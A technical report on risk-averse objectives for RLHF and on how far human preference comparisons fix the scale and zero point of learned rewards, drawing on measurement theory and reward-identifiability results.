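# Risk-averse objectives and the scale of rewards learned from preferences

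## What is a learned reward, and what does it mean to be risk-averse about it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, today usually a large language model, on people's judgments about which of two outputs is better. Developers use these judgments to train a second model, the reward model, which assigns a number, or reward, to any output. They then adjust the language model to produce outputs with high rewards, usually by maximizing the average reward. Some researchers prefer a more cautious, or risk-averse, objective, such as maximizing the average over the worst tenth of outputs, because the overall average can be high even when a few outputs are terrible. Such an objective depends on how far apart the rewards are and, in some versions, on where the zero point is. Comparisons between outputs only partly determine these properties, so a risk-averse objective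 can depend on an arbitrary choice made while fitting the reward. Measurement theory, the study of what numbers can and cannot represent, offers a way to tell when it does.

### From comparisons to a reward

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic RLHF pipeline in three steps. First, developers take a language model that can only continue text and fine-tune it on instructions paired with good answers, so that it answers a question instead of adding more questions. Second, people compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the developers train a reward model on these preferences. Third, the language model generates responses to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which most developers treated as the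 standard recipe around the release of ChatGPT, used roughly 10,000 examples in the first step, comparisons on 33,000 prompts in the second and 31,000 prompts in the third. Current recipes use many more rounds of training and add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, but RLHF is still the main method for training on preferences.

We write x for a prompt and y for a response. A policy π assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses, and here the policy is the language model. The reward r(x,y) is the reward model's numerical score for response y to prompt x.

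A reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Nobody supplies the right value of that number, since annotators supply only choices, so developers need an assumption that connects the two. The common one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a statistics paper of 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

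The logistic function σ turns any gap between two rewards into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or 73%, so the model predicts that about three in four annotators will choose the response with the higher reward. Each further unit multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7, so a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Developers train the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, they compute the loss −log σ(r(x,chosen) − r(x,rejected)), and they adjust the model to lower the average loss. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen response scores one unit above the rejected one and 1.31 if it scores one unit below, which leads to a stronger adjustment. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, adding the same constant to every score does not change any predicted choice, as Lambert points out.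 A reward of 3 therefore cannot be interpreted without knowing the alternative's score.

The third step then maximizes

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over prompts from a training set and over responses that the policy generates. The second term is a penalty. The reference policy π_ref is usually the model as it stood before this step, and the KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the new policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new one concentrates on responses that the old one rarely gave. Developers include it because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment, and a policy that departs too far from its starting point can reach responses that score well without being good. The KL coefficient β sets the rate of exchange: a large β keeps the policy near its starting point, and a small β gives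 the optimizer more room to raise the reward.

### One policy, many rewards

A language model samples its responses, so the same prompt can produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next. A policy therefore yields a distribution of rewards for each prompt. If the prompt is also drawn at random, the distribution is wider, because rewards vary across prompts as well as across responses. Apart from its KL term, the standard objective depends only on the mean of this distribution.

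Suppose people ask a model a medical question. In 70% of samples it gives a helpful answer with reward 2, in 20% a vague one with reward 1, and in 10% a dangerous one with reward −4. The expected reward is 0.7 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = 1.2. A second model always gives the vague answer, so its reward is always 1. The first model has the higher expected reward, even though one in ten of its answers is dangerous.

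Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) object in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* that earlier safety methods that cap the expected harmfulness of outputs do not directly limit how often toxic outputs appear, because good outputs offset bad ones in the expectation. They trained small language models (GPT-2 and GPT-J) to complete film reviews and online comments, many of which began in a hostile tone, and concentrated the training on the worst outcomes. The GPT-2 models trained this way scored higher than those trained with ordinary RLHF, especially on the most negative prompts. The scores came from ready-made sentiment and toxicity classifiers, so the result is evidence that such training can raise the lower tail of a given score. It does not establish what the score should be when people's comparisons are the only information available.

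The appropriate degree of caution depends on the use. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that even a small probability of severe harm may be unacceptable in medical advice, legal assistance and disaster management, whereas too much caution in casual conversation and creative writing makes a model less helpful and less varied. They trained a single model that takes the desired degree of caution as an input, so users can set it without retraining.

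### Measures of risk

A risk measure turns a distribution of rewards R into one number, which can be used to rank policies. The table applies the six measures that matter here to the first medical model, with expected reward at the top for comparison. The second model's reward is always 1, so its value is 1 on every line.

| Measure | Formula | Value for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | E[R] | 1.2 |
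| Quantile (value at risk), α = 0.2 | q_α(R) = the smallest z with P(R ≤ z) ≥ α | 1 |
| CVaR (conditional value at risk), α = 0.2 | max over η of { η − (1/α) · E[max(η − R, 0)] } | −1.5 |
| Mean minus variance, λ = 0.1 | E[R] − λ · Var(R) | 0.88 |
| Mean minus standard deviation, k = 0.5 | E[R] − k · SD(R) | 0.31 |
| Entropic risk, θ = 1 | −(1/θ) · log E[exp(−θR)] | −1.73 |
| Expected concave utility | E[u(R)], here with u(r) = r for r ≥ 0 and u(r) = 3r for r < 0 | 0.4 |

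The quantile is the reward level that marks off the worst fraction α of outcomes. In the example, 10% of outcomes have a reward of −4 and 30% have a reward of 1 or below, so the 20% quantile is 1. The quantile doesn't depend on how far below it the worse outcomes fall. If the dangerous answer had a reward of −40, the quantile would still be 1, and the two medical models would still tie.

CVaR is the average reward within that worst fraction. In the example, the worst 20% of answers consists of the dangerous answers and an equal share of vague ones, so CVaR is (−4 + 1)/2 = −1.5. If the dangerous answers had a reward of −40 instead, CVaR would fall to −19.5. Higher rewards are better throughout this report, so CVaR averages over the lower tail. Writers on finance more often describe the same quantity as an average over the largest losses.

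Chaudhary and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both define CVaR as the average of all rewards at or below the quantile. In the example, this average includes every vague answer, so it covers 30% of outcomes instead of 20% and comes to −0.67. The formula in the table, which Liu and colleagues use for training, averages over exactly the worst fraction, and the two versions can differ only when the distribution has jumps. In the formula, η is an adjustable threshold, and its best value is the quantile itself. The quantile in the example is 1, which gives 1 − 5 × (0.1 × 5) = −1.5.

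The next two measures subtract a penalty for spread. In the example, the variance is 3.16 and the standard deviation is 1.78. Variance is in squared units of reward, and standard deviation is in the same units as reward. Although λ and k both express a degree of caution, λ therefore has units of 1/reward and k has no units. Both measures penalize spread in either direction, so a rare, unusually good answer can lower a policy's score.

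Entropic risk gives low rewards exponentially more weight. With θ = 1, the expectation inside the logarithm is 5.63, and the dangerous answer contributes 5.46 of it despite having a probability of only one tenth. As θ goes to zero, the measure approaches expected reward. At θ = 0.1 its value is 1.02, just above the sure reward of 1, so the ranking of the two medical models reverses between θ = 0.1 and θ = 1.

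The last line of the table uses the oldest approach, which applies an increasing concave function u to each reward and then takes the expectation. Because u is concave, an extra unit of reward adds less the higher the reward already is. The u in the table counts each unit below zero three times as much as each unit above it. It is often convenient to convert the result back into a reward using the certainty equivalent, which is the guaranteed reward c with u(c) = E[u(R)]. Here c is 0.4, so under this u the first medical model is as good as one that always earns 0.4. Entropic risk is the certainty equivalent for u(r) = −exp(−θr).

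All of these have been studied in reinforcement learning outside language models. Chaudhary and colleagues mention mean-variance criteria, entropic criteria, and distortion measures (which reweight outcomes by their rank in the distribution). They describe CVaR as the more studied choice.

### What kind of number is a reward?

The formulas above subtract rewards, square them and put them into exponents. This causes no difficulty in the engineering problems that reinforcement learning was developed for, because the designer specifies the reward in advance and it often measures something physical, such as a machine's energy use. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, argue that RLHF adopted control theory's optimization methods along with assumptions that had not been examined in the new setting, including that any preference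 can be quantified and measured. A reward learned from comparisons represents people's choices, so which operations on it are meaningful depends on how far those choices determine its numerical value.

Measurement theory deals with this, and temperature is its standard example. Suppose it was 10 degrees Celsius at dawn, 20 at noon and 25 at three o'clock. In Fahrenheit, the same readings are 50, 68 and 77. The noon reading is twice the dawn reading in Celsius but only 1.36 times it in Fahrenheit, so whether noon was "twice as hot" depends on the scale. On both scales, however, the rise before noon was twice the rise after it (10 degrees against 5 in Celsius, 18 against 9 in Fahrenheit). This is because converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32. Subtracting one reading from another cancels the 32, and dividing one difference by another cancels the 1.8.

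The usual classification of scales came out of a dispute about whether sensations such as loudness can be measured. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated the question for seven years from 1932 and ended about as divided as it began. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, proposed that there are several kinds of measurement, distinguished by which changes to the numbers preserve the information they represent.

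| Scale | Permitted changes | Example | Statistics that become available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any one-to-one relabeling | numbers of football players | number of cases, mode |
| Ordinal | any increasing function | hardness of minerals | median, percentiles |
| Interval | x → ax + b, with a > 0 | Celsius and Fahrenheit, calendar dates | mean, standard deviation |
| Ratio | x → ax, with a > 0 | length, weight | coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) |

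The last column follows from the second. An item at the median of a distribution stays at the median under any increasing transformation, while an item at the mean is sure to stay there only under a linear one. Stevens allowed exceptions to the table. Psychologists routinely compute means on scales that are only ordinal, and he granted this practice "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because it often leads to fruitful results. He added that such means are in error to the extent that the steps of the scale are unequal.

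Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, turned the idea into a general test. In their account, an assignment of numbers is a scale if it represents a given set of facts, such as which of two rods is longer. An admissible transformation turns one such assignment into another that represents the same facts. Their list of scale types is longer than Stevens's and includes the difference scale, which has a fixed unit and a free zero point (x → x + b), and the absolute scale of counting, which allows no change. They define a numerical statement as meaningful if and only if no admissible transformation changes whether it is true. By this test, the statement about the two rises is meaningful for Celsius and Fahrenheit, but "twice as hot" is not. For a learned reward, the facts are the recorded comparisons, and an admissible transformation is any change after which the reward still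 explains them equally well.

The test applies to whole statements, not to single operations. Suppes and Zinnes show that on an interval scale one cannot meaningfully assert that the maximum temperatures of two days add up to more than that of a third. The assertion is true for readings of 1, 2 and 2, but false if the zero point is shifted so that they become 0, 1 and 1. But it is meaningful to assert that the mean maximum in January exceeded the mean maximum in February, although computing a mean also involves adding temperatures. The same holds for risk measures. The CVaR of −1.5 in the example would change under a new unit or zero, which is harmless as long as the comparison between policies stays the same.

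Louis Narens's later book on the criterion, *Theories of Meaningfulness* (Routledge), gives it a broader rationale. It counts an assertion as meaningful for a part of science if the assertion belongs to the subject matter that part sets out to describe. For example, degrees Fahrenheit are useful for recording meteorological facts, but they are not part of meteorology's subject matter.

A statement is true or false once its scale is named, so an engineer may find all this too strict. "Today was 1.1 times as hot as yesterday in degrees Fahrenheit" has a truth value. Likewise, a developer who computes CVaR uses a particular reward model with definite numbers, and there is a fact about which policy has the better CVaR. Suppes and Zinnes agree that the temperature statement has a truth value, but reply that it describes the weather relative to an arbitrary choice of units. If the choice of Fahrenheit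 were not arbitrary, some meteorological experiment would distinguish it from centigrade, and that experiment would shrink the set of admissible transformations.

This reply seems right for RLHF, where the reward is meant to carry people's preferences into training. If a ranking of policies holds for one reward model and reverses for another that fits every comparison just as well, the ranking depends on something other than those preferences. A further observation of people would answer this objection if it would have come out differently had the scale been different.

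A risk measure can pass the invariance test and still be a poor guide to action. Suppes and Zinnes allow in a footnote that invariance may be necessary for meaningfulness without being sufficient. In the medical example, the quantile did not move when the dangerous answer became ten times worse, and this was not due to a change of scale.

In risk-averse RLHF, the criterion is whether a risk measure ranks policies the same way under every transformation of the reward that the preference data allow. Suppose one policy has a higher value than another under a risk measure whose parameter (α, λ, k, θ or the function u) is held fixed. If it still has the higher value under every other reward that accounts for the human comparisons equally well, its advantage follows from the data and the chosen degree of caution. If some such reward reverses the order, the advantage depends on how the reward happened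 to be fitted.

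## How much of the reward do human comparisons determine?

How much of the reward human comparisons determine depends on what people judge and on what developers assume about how people choose. A ranking without errors shows only which response is better. How often people prefer one response to another can also show how far apart the rewards are, but only if developers assume something about why people sometimes disagree.

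### Matching data to uses

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, devised a general test of whether a kind of data is good enough for a given purpose. They treat a data source as a function f that assigns to each reward the data it would generate, given unlimited samples. If f(r₁) = f(r₂), no amount of such data can distinguish r₁ from r₂. They treat a use of the reward as another function g, such as the function that returns the best policy. The data source suffices for the use if

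f(r₁) = f(r₂) implies g(r₁) = g(r₂) for all rewards r₁ and r₂.

Skalse and colleagues say that a use of the reward tolerates the ambiguity of the data if its result stays the same under every change of reward that leaves the data f the same. This is the invariance test from measurement theory, with those changes as the admissible transformations and the ranking of policies as the use. They mostly study policies that maximize expected reward and leave risk-sensitive objectives to future work.

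Their framework implies that anything computed from the data is at least as ambiguous as the data, so no further processing can recover a distinction that f has erased. It also implies that if two sources each rule out some rewards that the other allows, using both leaves less ambiguity than using either alone.

The table applies the test to a language model. In each row, r is one reward that fits the data and r′ is any other that fits equally well. The factors a and a(x) are positive.

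| What people supply | Assumption | Rewards that fit equally well |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free rankings within each prompt | none | r′ = f_x(r), with any increasing f_x for each prompt |
| Choice frequencies within each prompt | Bradley–Terry, known noise | r′ = r + C(x) |
| Choice frequencies within each prompt | Bradley–Terry, one unknown noise level | r′ = a·r + C(x) |
| Choice frequencies within each prompt | Bradley–Terry, unknown noise that varies by prompt | r′ = a(x)·r + C(x) |
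| Choice frequencies within each prompt | unknown link function, rich set of responses | r′ = a·r + C(x) |
| Choice frequencies within each prompt | unknown link function, few responses | a wider set that depends on the responses |
| Choices between gambles within each prompt | expected utility | r′ = a(x)·r + C(x) |
| Choices between gambles that mix prompts | expected utility | r′ = a·r + C |

### Rankings and choice frequencies

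Suppose annotators rank three responses to a prompt as A, then B, then C, and never make mistakes. Rewards of 3, 1 and 0 fit this ranking, but so do 10, 1 and 0. Applying any increasing function to the rewards preserves the ranking, and the function can differ from prompt to prompt because annotators compare only responses to the same prompt.

Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, recount how economists in the early twentieth century discovered that a ranking of baskets of goods was enough for the theory of consumer demand. They came to regard choices as evidence only of a ranking, since picking one option over another does not show how strongly a person prefers it.

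Error-free rankings do not determine the size of the gaps between rewards in a Bradley–Terry reward model. Widening the gap between winner and loser always lowers the training loss, so no finite gap is best. The gaps in the finished model therefore depend on how long training lasts and on any penalty for large rewards.

Frequencies contain more information. In the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of the odds equals the difference of the rewards:

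log[P/(1 − P)] = r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂).

If people prefer A to B 88% of the time, B to C 73% of the time and A to C 95% of the time, the gaps are 2, 1 and 3. Any other reward r′ that predicts the same frequencies must have the same gaps, so r′(x,y₁) − r′(x,y₂) = r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) for every pair. Rearranging gives

r′(x,y₁) − r(x,y₁) = r′(x,y₂) − r(x,y₂).

The difference between the two rewards is therefore a prompt offset C(x), which is the same for all responses to x. Within a prompt, the reward is on a difference scale, and each prompt has its own zero point. A developer could add 5 to the reward of every answer to a medical question and subtract 5 from the reward of every poem without changing any predicted choice. The reward model outputs definite numbers for both kinds of prompt, but the comparisons can't show whether their levels are right relative to each other.

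The unit is fixed only if developers know how noisy people's choices are. A more general form of the model is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = σ([r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)]/τ),

where τ is the noise level. With a small τ people nearly always pick the response with the higher reward, and with a large τ they choose almost at random. The frequencies now determine only the ratio of the gap to τ, so doubling both changes nothing. If r with noise τ and r′ with noise τ′ both fit, every gap in r′ is τ′/τ times the corresponding gap in r, which gives r′ = a·r + C(x) with a = τ′/τ. The usual formula sets τ = 1, which is a convention and not a finding about people. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, ignore τ for most of their work on the ground that scaling the reward has the same effect, as long as choices are not deterministic.

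If the noise can differ between prompts, the same argument gives a separate factor a(x) = τ′(x)/τ(x) for each prompt. Suppose people prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one 95% of the time on an arithmetic question, and one poem to another 73% of the time. With equal noise, the reward gap is 3 for the arithmetic answers and 1 for the poems. If people are three times as noisy about poems, the same frequencies give a gap of 3 for both.

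People may also favor some responses for reasons that developers do not want in the reward, such as length. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) analyzes a model that can represent this. In this report's notation, the odds of choosing a over b are exp([u(a) − u(b)]/τ + α(a) − α(b)), where u is the utility, τ is the noise level, and α(a) can stand for a fixed leaning toward a. At a single noise level, the choice frequencies determine only the sum u/τ + α. If the noise level changes while α stays the same, for example because annotators get more time in a second round, the log odds change in proportion to the difference in u. The paper proves that u is then unique up to unit and zero. The scale of u is still undetermined, because multiplying u and τ by the same positive number leaves the odds unchanged.

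### When the link function is unknown

So far the logistic function has converted reward gaps into probabilities. Suppose instead that the probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ is F(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where developers know only that the link function F is increasing and the same for all pairs.

This weaker assumption can still yield an interval scale. Suppose r with link F and r′ with link F′ predict the same frequencies. Pairs with equal gaps in r then have equal frequencies and therefore equal gaps in r′, so some increasing function k converts every gap in r into the corresponding gap in r′. In both rewards, the gap between A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, so k(d + e) = k(d) + k(e). If the responses are varied enough for their rewards to fill an interval, this equation holds for all gaps that fit inside the interval, and its only increasing solutions have the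 form k(d) = a·d. *Normative Ceilings and Stochastic Giving* (2023) uses the same step to prove uniqueness in another model of random choice. So r′ = a·r + C(x), with the same factor a for all prompts if they share the link.

The argument fails with few responses. In the earlier example, A beats B 88% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time and A beats C 95% of the time. The logistic link gives A, B and C rewards of 3, 1 and 0. But rewards of 10, 1 and 0 fit equally well with a link F that takes the values F(1) = 0.73, F(9) = 0.88 and F(10) = 0.95. The gap between A and B is twice the gap between B and C under the first reward and nine times as large under the second, so no change of unit and zero turns one reward into the other. Adding a response D that loses to A 73% of the time and beats B 73% of the time rules out the second reward without any assumption about the shape of F, because the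 gap between A and B then consists of two steps, each as large as the gap between B and C.

The economist Gerard Debreu published the general theorem in 1958 and included it in a longer treatment the next year (*Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*). It gives conditions under which there is a utility function whose differences are in the same order as the choice frequencies, and this function is unique up to its unit and zero. Let p(a,b) be the frequency with which a person chooses a over b, with p(a,b) + p(b,a) = 1. One condition is that if p(a,b) ≤ p(c,d), then p(a,c) ≤ p(b,d). Another, called "solvability", is that if some options beat a with frequencies below and above q, then some option beats a with frequency exactly q. Baccelli and Mongin stress that theorems of this kind need either a solvability condition or strong assumptions about the set of options.

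They also point out that the uniqueness depends on the chosen format. Let v = e^r, so that the rewards 3, 1 and 0 become 20.1, 2.7 and 1. The Bradley–Terry model can then be written as P = v(y₁)/[v(y₁) + v(y₂)], which predicts the same choices from ratios of v instead of differences of r. The data therefore cannot show that r, rather than v, is the real reward. Developers obtain an interval scale by deciding to treat equal choice frequencies as equal differences in reward. That decision does not establish whether the differences measure how much outcomes matter.

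Some patterns of choice do not fit any simple difference model. Baccelli and Mongin retell Leonard Savage's example of a boy who slightly favors a pony over an ordinary bicycle and a better bicycle over the pony, but takes the better bicycle over the ordinary one without hesitation. If he makes each of the two close choices 51% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that he would choose the better bicycle over the ordinary one only 52% of the time. The same could happen with two responses that are nearly identical except that one contains a spelling mistake. Almost everyone would prefer the correct version, even if both were close to a toss-up against a response written in a different style. The fitted reward would then be a compromise between the small gaps implied by the close choices and the large gap implied by the near-unanimous one.

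### Choices between gambles

Gambles offer a way to measure gaps that does not depend on noise at all. Suppose a person is indifferent between getting B for sure and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. If the person maximizes expected utility, then u(B) = p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(C), and therefore

p = [u(B) − u(C)]/[u(A) − u(C)].

The probability p is one third with utilities of 3, 1 and 0, and one tenth with utilities of 10, 1 and 0. A single answer can therefore distinguish two rewards that rank the outcomes identically. Multiplying all utilities by a positive number or adding a constant to all of them leaves p unchanged, and von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that no other transformation preserves all of a person's choices between gambles.

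If people compare only gambles between responses to the same prompt, each prompt's rewards have their own unit and zero. If the gambles also mix outcomes from different prompts, the rewards for all prompts share one unit and zero. Baccelli and Mongin note that, as with comparisons of differences, this uniqueness depends on the form of the representation. The exponential of expected utility ranks gambles the same way as expected utility, so the utility function u is unique, up to its unit and zero, only if a gamble's value must be the expected value of u.

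### Why noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfect ones

Skalse and colleagues work with tasks that take many steps, such as games or robot control. At each step the agent takes an action a in a state s, moves, possibly at random, to a next state s′, and receives a reward R(s,a,s′). A trajectory is a whole run of steps from a starting state, and a fragment is a finite piece of one. The return G is the sum of the rewards, with the reward received t steps after the first multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

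Many results in this setting involve potential shaping, which replaces R(s,a,s′) with R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some function Φ on states. The added terms cancel along a trajectory, so the return changes only by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. If Φ is the same in every starting state, all returns shift by the same constant. The table lists what Skalse and colleagues proved, leaving aside rewards for steps that can never occur.

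| Data, in unlimited amounts | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of fragments (Theorem 3.8) | nothing |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories (3.9) | a constant added to all returns |
| Error-free order of fragments (3.10) | at least a common factor, and at most any increasing transformation that keeps zero at zero |
| Error-free order of whole trajectories (3.11) | at least a common factor and a constant added to all returns, possibly more |
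| Preferences between gambles on whole trajectories (3.12) | exactly a common factor and a constant added to all returns |

The noisy comparisons in the table follow the logistic formula, applied to returns, with a known noise level τ. Noisy comparisons of fragments determine R completely because people can compare a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is 0. If P is the probability that they prefer the step, the formula gives R(s,a,s′) = τ·log[P/(1 − P)], which also fixes the zero point of R.

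Error-free comparisons of fragments determine more of the reward in some environments than in others. Skalse and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, whose rewards are 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice gives a return of 1 + γ, the same as taking the second action once. Only multiplying both rewards by the same factor preserves this tie, so the order of fragments fixes the ratio of the two rewards. In another example, the agent receives a positive reward once and zero ever after. The order of fragments then shows only that the first reward is positive.

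A language model that answers a prompt is a one-step version of this setting, with the prompt as the starting state and the response as the action. Potential shaping then subtracts Φ(x) from every reward for prompt x, so the offset C(x) equals −Φ(x). For whole trajectories, Skalse and colleagues allow only a single constant because they assume comparisons between trajectories with different starting states. In RLHF, people compare responses to the same prompt, so Φ can differ between prompts.

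In the logistic model, people who make mistakes provide more information than people who don't, because how often they err depends on the gap in reward. A perfect judge prefers A to B whether the gap is 0.1 or 10, but a noisy one would prefer A about 52% of the time in the first case and almost always in the second. Skalse and colleagues caution that this relies "very heavily" on the precise structure of the noise and on unlimited data, and would not hold for many other kinds of noise. If annotators picked the wrong response 10% of the time regardless of the gap, the data would reveal only a ranking, as with a perfect judge.

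The assumed form of noise matters most for very bad responses, which are also the ones that risk-averse objectives emphasize. Suppose a good answer beats a poor one 99% of the time and a dangerous one 99.99% of the time. With a logistic link, the reward gaps are 4.6 and 9.2, so the dangerous answer is twice as far below the good one as the poor answer is. With a cumulative normal link, which is also common, the gaps are 2.3 and 3.7, and the dangerous answer is only 1.6 times as far below. Frequencies near 100% are also hard to estimate. If the good answer wins 100 comparisons out of 100, a logistic gap of 3.5 would produce that result about 5% of the time, and any larger gap would produce it more often. The comparisons therefore set a rough lower limit on the gap between the good and dangerous answers, but no upper limit.

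### Comparisons based on summed rewards

For multi-step tasks, researchers usually assume that people compare two segments of behavior by the sum of the rewards in each. Knox and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, such comparisons can fail to determine which policies maximize expected return. They give three conditions under which this happens.

Comparisons without noise may not determine rewards precisely enough to identify the best action. Suppose an agent can choose a safe action with reward 0 or a risky one that leads to a win or a loss with equal probability, and the loss has a reward of −10. If the win has a reward of 11, the risky action has an expected reward of 0.5 and is better than the safe one. If the win has a reward of 9, the expected reward is −0.5 and the safe action is better. In both cases, a perfect judge of outcomes prefers the win to the safe outcome and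 the safe outcome to the loss, so the comparisons do not show which action is right. For the same reason, Skalse and colleagues find that error-free comparisons do not always suffice for computing an optimal policy, although most of the other data sources they study do.

Another failure arises when people compare segments of equal length but runs can differ in length. Adding a constant to the reward for each step raises both segments' totals equally, so the predicted choices stay the same. The constant can still change what the agent does. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If the learned reward is 2 points higher at every step, the agent gains 1 point per step and does best by never reaching the goal. This problem does not arise in Skalse and colleagues' result on noisy comparisons of fragments, because they allow comparisons between fragments of different lengths,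 including empty ones.

In the remaining case, segments are a single step long, so the discount factor doesn't affect the sum of rewards and the comparisons cannot reveal it. Knox and colleagues note that the best-known applications to language models use such segments. But when the whole task is a single response, there are no later rewards to discount and all runs have the same length, so only the problem with error-free judgments applies.

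Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge segments by regret, which measures how far the decisions in a segment fall short of the best possible ones. If a win is worth 11, a person who judges by regret prefers the risky action even when it loses. Comparisons based on regret always determine the set of optimal policies, with or without noise. In a delivery game, the regret model also predicted 1,812 preferences from 50 people better than the model based on sums.

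However, knowing the set of optimal policies is not enough to optimize a risk-averse objective. In the risky example, error-free regret judgments are the same whether the win is worth 11 or 1,000. If the objective is the mean minus 0.1 standard deviations, the risky action scores −0.55 in the first case and 444.5 in the second, while the safe action scores 0 in both.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that the regret model recovers people's goals only if their beliefs about the environment are correct. They suggest adding to the summed reward the value a person expects from the final state onward. Under their axioms, such comparisons reveal a reward that ranks gambles correctly even if people's beliefs are wrong. But the axioms assume that people rank gambles by expected cumulative reward, so the result does not apply to people who are themselves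 cautious.

### Demonstrations

Developers can also infer a reward from what an expert does, a method known as inverse reinforcement learning. Most work of this kind assumes that the expert maximizes expected return, perhaps with some noise. Such an expert's behavior depends on the reward only through its average over the possible next states. Skalse and colleagues prove that demonstrations by a noisily optimal expert leave open both potential shaping and any change of R that preserves this average,

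E[R(s,a,s′)] over s′, for every state s and action a.

Suppose an action leads to one of two final states with equal probability. The expected reward is 1 if the states have rewards of 1 and 1, and also if they have rewards of 3 and −1. An expert who maximizes expected reward treats the two cases identically, so no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. But the standard deviation is 0 in the first case and 2 in the second, and the average over the worst half of outcomes (CVaR at α = 0.5) is 1 in the first and −1 in the second. If the alternative is a sure reward of 0.5, a policy that maximizes this CVaR takes the action in the first case and avoids it in the second.

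Comparisons of outcomes distinguish the two cases. With rewards of 1 and 1, people choose between the two final states at random. With rewards of 3 and −1, the gap is 4, and under the Bradley–Terry model with τ = 1 they prefer the better state 98% of the time. Demonstrations in a second environment with different odds would also help. If the first state had a probability of three quarters, the mean would still be 1 for the first pair of rewards but 2 for the second. So a reward learned from demonstrations can mislead even a risk-neutral agent when the odds change.

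The ambiguity vanishes if the reward depends only on the state and the action, because the reward then has no variation across next states to redistribute, though some potential shaping usually remains. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes that some earlier analyses missed the additional structure because they restricted the reward in this way. It also points out that the usual models of experts are wrong in practice, partly because people are often sensitive to risk. A cautious expert would behave differently in the two cases above, but developers could use this difference to infer the rewards only if they knew how cautious the expert was.

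The reward r(x,y) of a language model depends only on the prompt and the response, so this ambiguity arises only if what matters is what happens after someone acts on the response, rather than the response itself. For example, medical advice might help most patients and harm a few, and an annotator who judges it by its average effect gives it a single number that does not show how much the effects vary.

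## Which risk measures survive a change of unit and zero point?

Comparisons within a single prompt don't determine the reward's unit or zero point if the noise level is unknown, so r′ = a·r + b fits as well as r for any positive a and any b. We assume for now that a and b are the same for every prompt, as they are when people choose between gambles that mix prompts. Offsets that differ by prompt can cause further reversals. Under this assumption, a risk measure gives a meaningful ranking only if the ranking stays the same for every positive a and every b.

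A choice between two policies is enough to distinguish most of the measures. The first policy always earns a reward of 1. The second earns 0 or 3 with equal probability, so its mean is 1.5, its variance 2.25 and its standard deviation 1.5. Multiplying all rewards by 10 turns this into a choice between a sure 10 and an even chance of 0 or 30. Adding 10 instead turns it into a choice between a sure 11 and an even chance of 10 or 13. All three versions fit the preference data equally well.

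### Measures that move with the reward

A risk measure ρ passes the test if it changes exactly as a single reward does:

ρ(a·R + b) = a·ρ(R) + b.

If a risk measure satisfies ρ(a·R + b) = a·ρ(R) + b for every a > 0 and every b, then it ranks R₁ and R₂ in the same order after both are multiplied by a and increased by b. Risk theorists usually split this equation into two properties: translation invariance, ρ(R + b) = ρ(R) + b, and positive homogeneity, ρ(a·R) = a·ρ(R).

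Expected reward has both. So does the quantile, because the fraction of outcomes at or below z is the same as the fraction of transformed outcomes at or below a·z + b. For CVaR, replace the threshold η in its formula by a·η′ + b:

max over η′ of { a·η′ + b − (1/α) · E[max(a·η′ − a·R, 0)] } = a·CVaR(R) + b.

At α = 0.8, the worst 80% of the gamble's outcomes consists of the 50% with reward 0 and another 30% with reward 3, so its CVaR is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, which is higher than the sure reward of 1. Multiplying all rewards by 10 changes these values to 11.25 and 10, so the gamble still ranks higher. If α is below 0.75, the sure reward ranks higher in every unit.

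The same reasoning covers any weighted average of quantiles with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Each quantile becomes a times its old value plus b, and so does their average. CVaR is the special case that puts equal weight on the lowest fraction α of the quantiles and none on the rest. These averages are called distortion risk measures, and *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists translation invariance and positive homogeneity among their properties.

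Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, argue that every sensible risk measure for robots has both properties. They imagine an agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the robot's random costs. They write that if all costs are multiplied by some factor, the deposit should be multiplied by the same factor, because this "corresponds to simply changing the units of cost". The argument relies on their assumption that costs are money.

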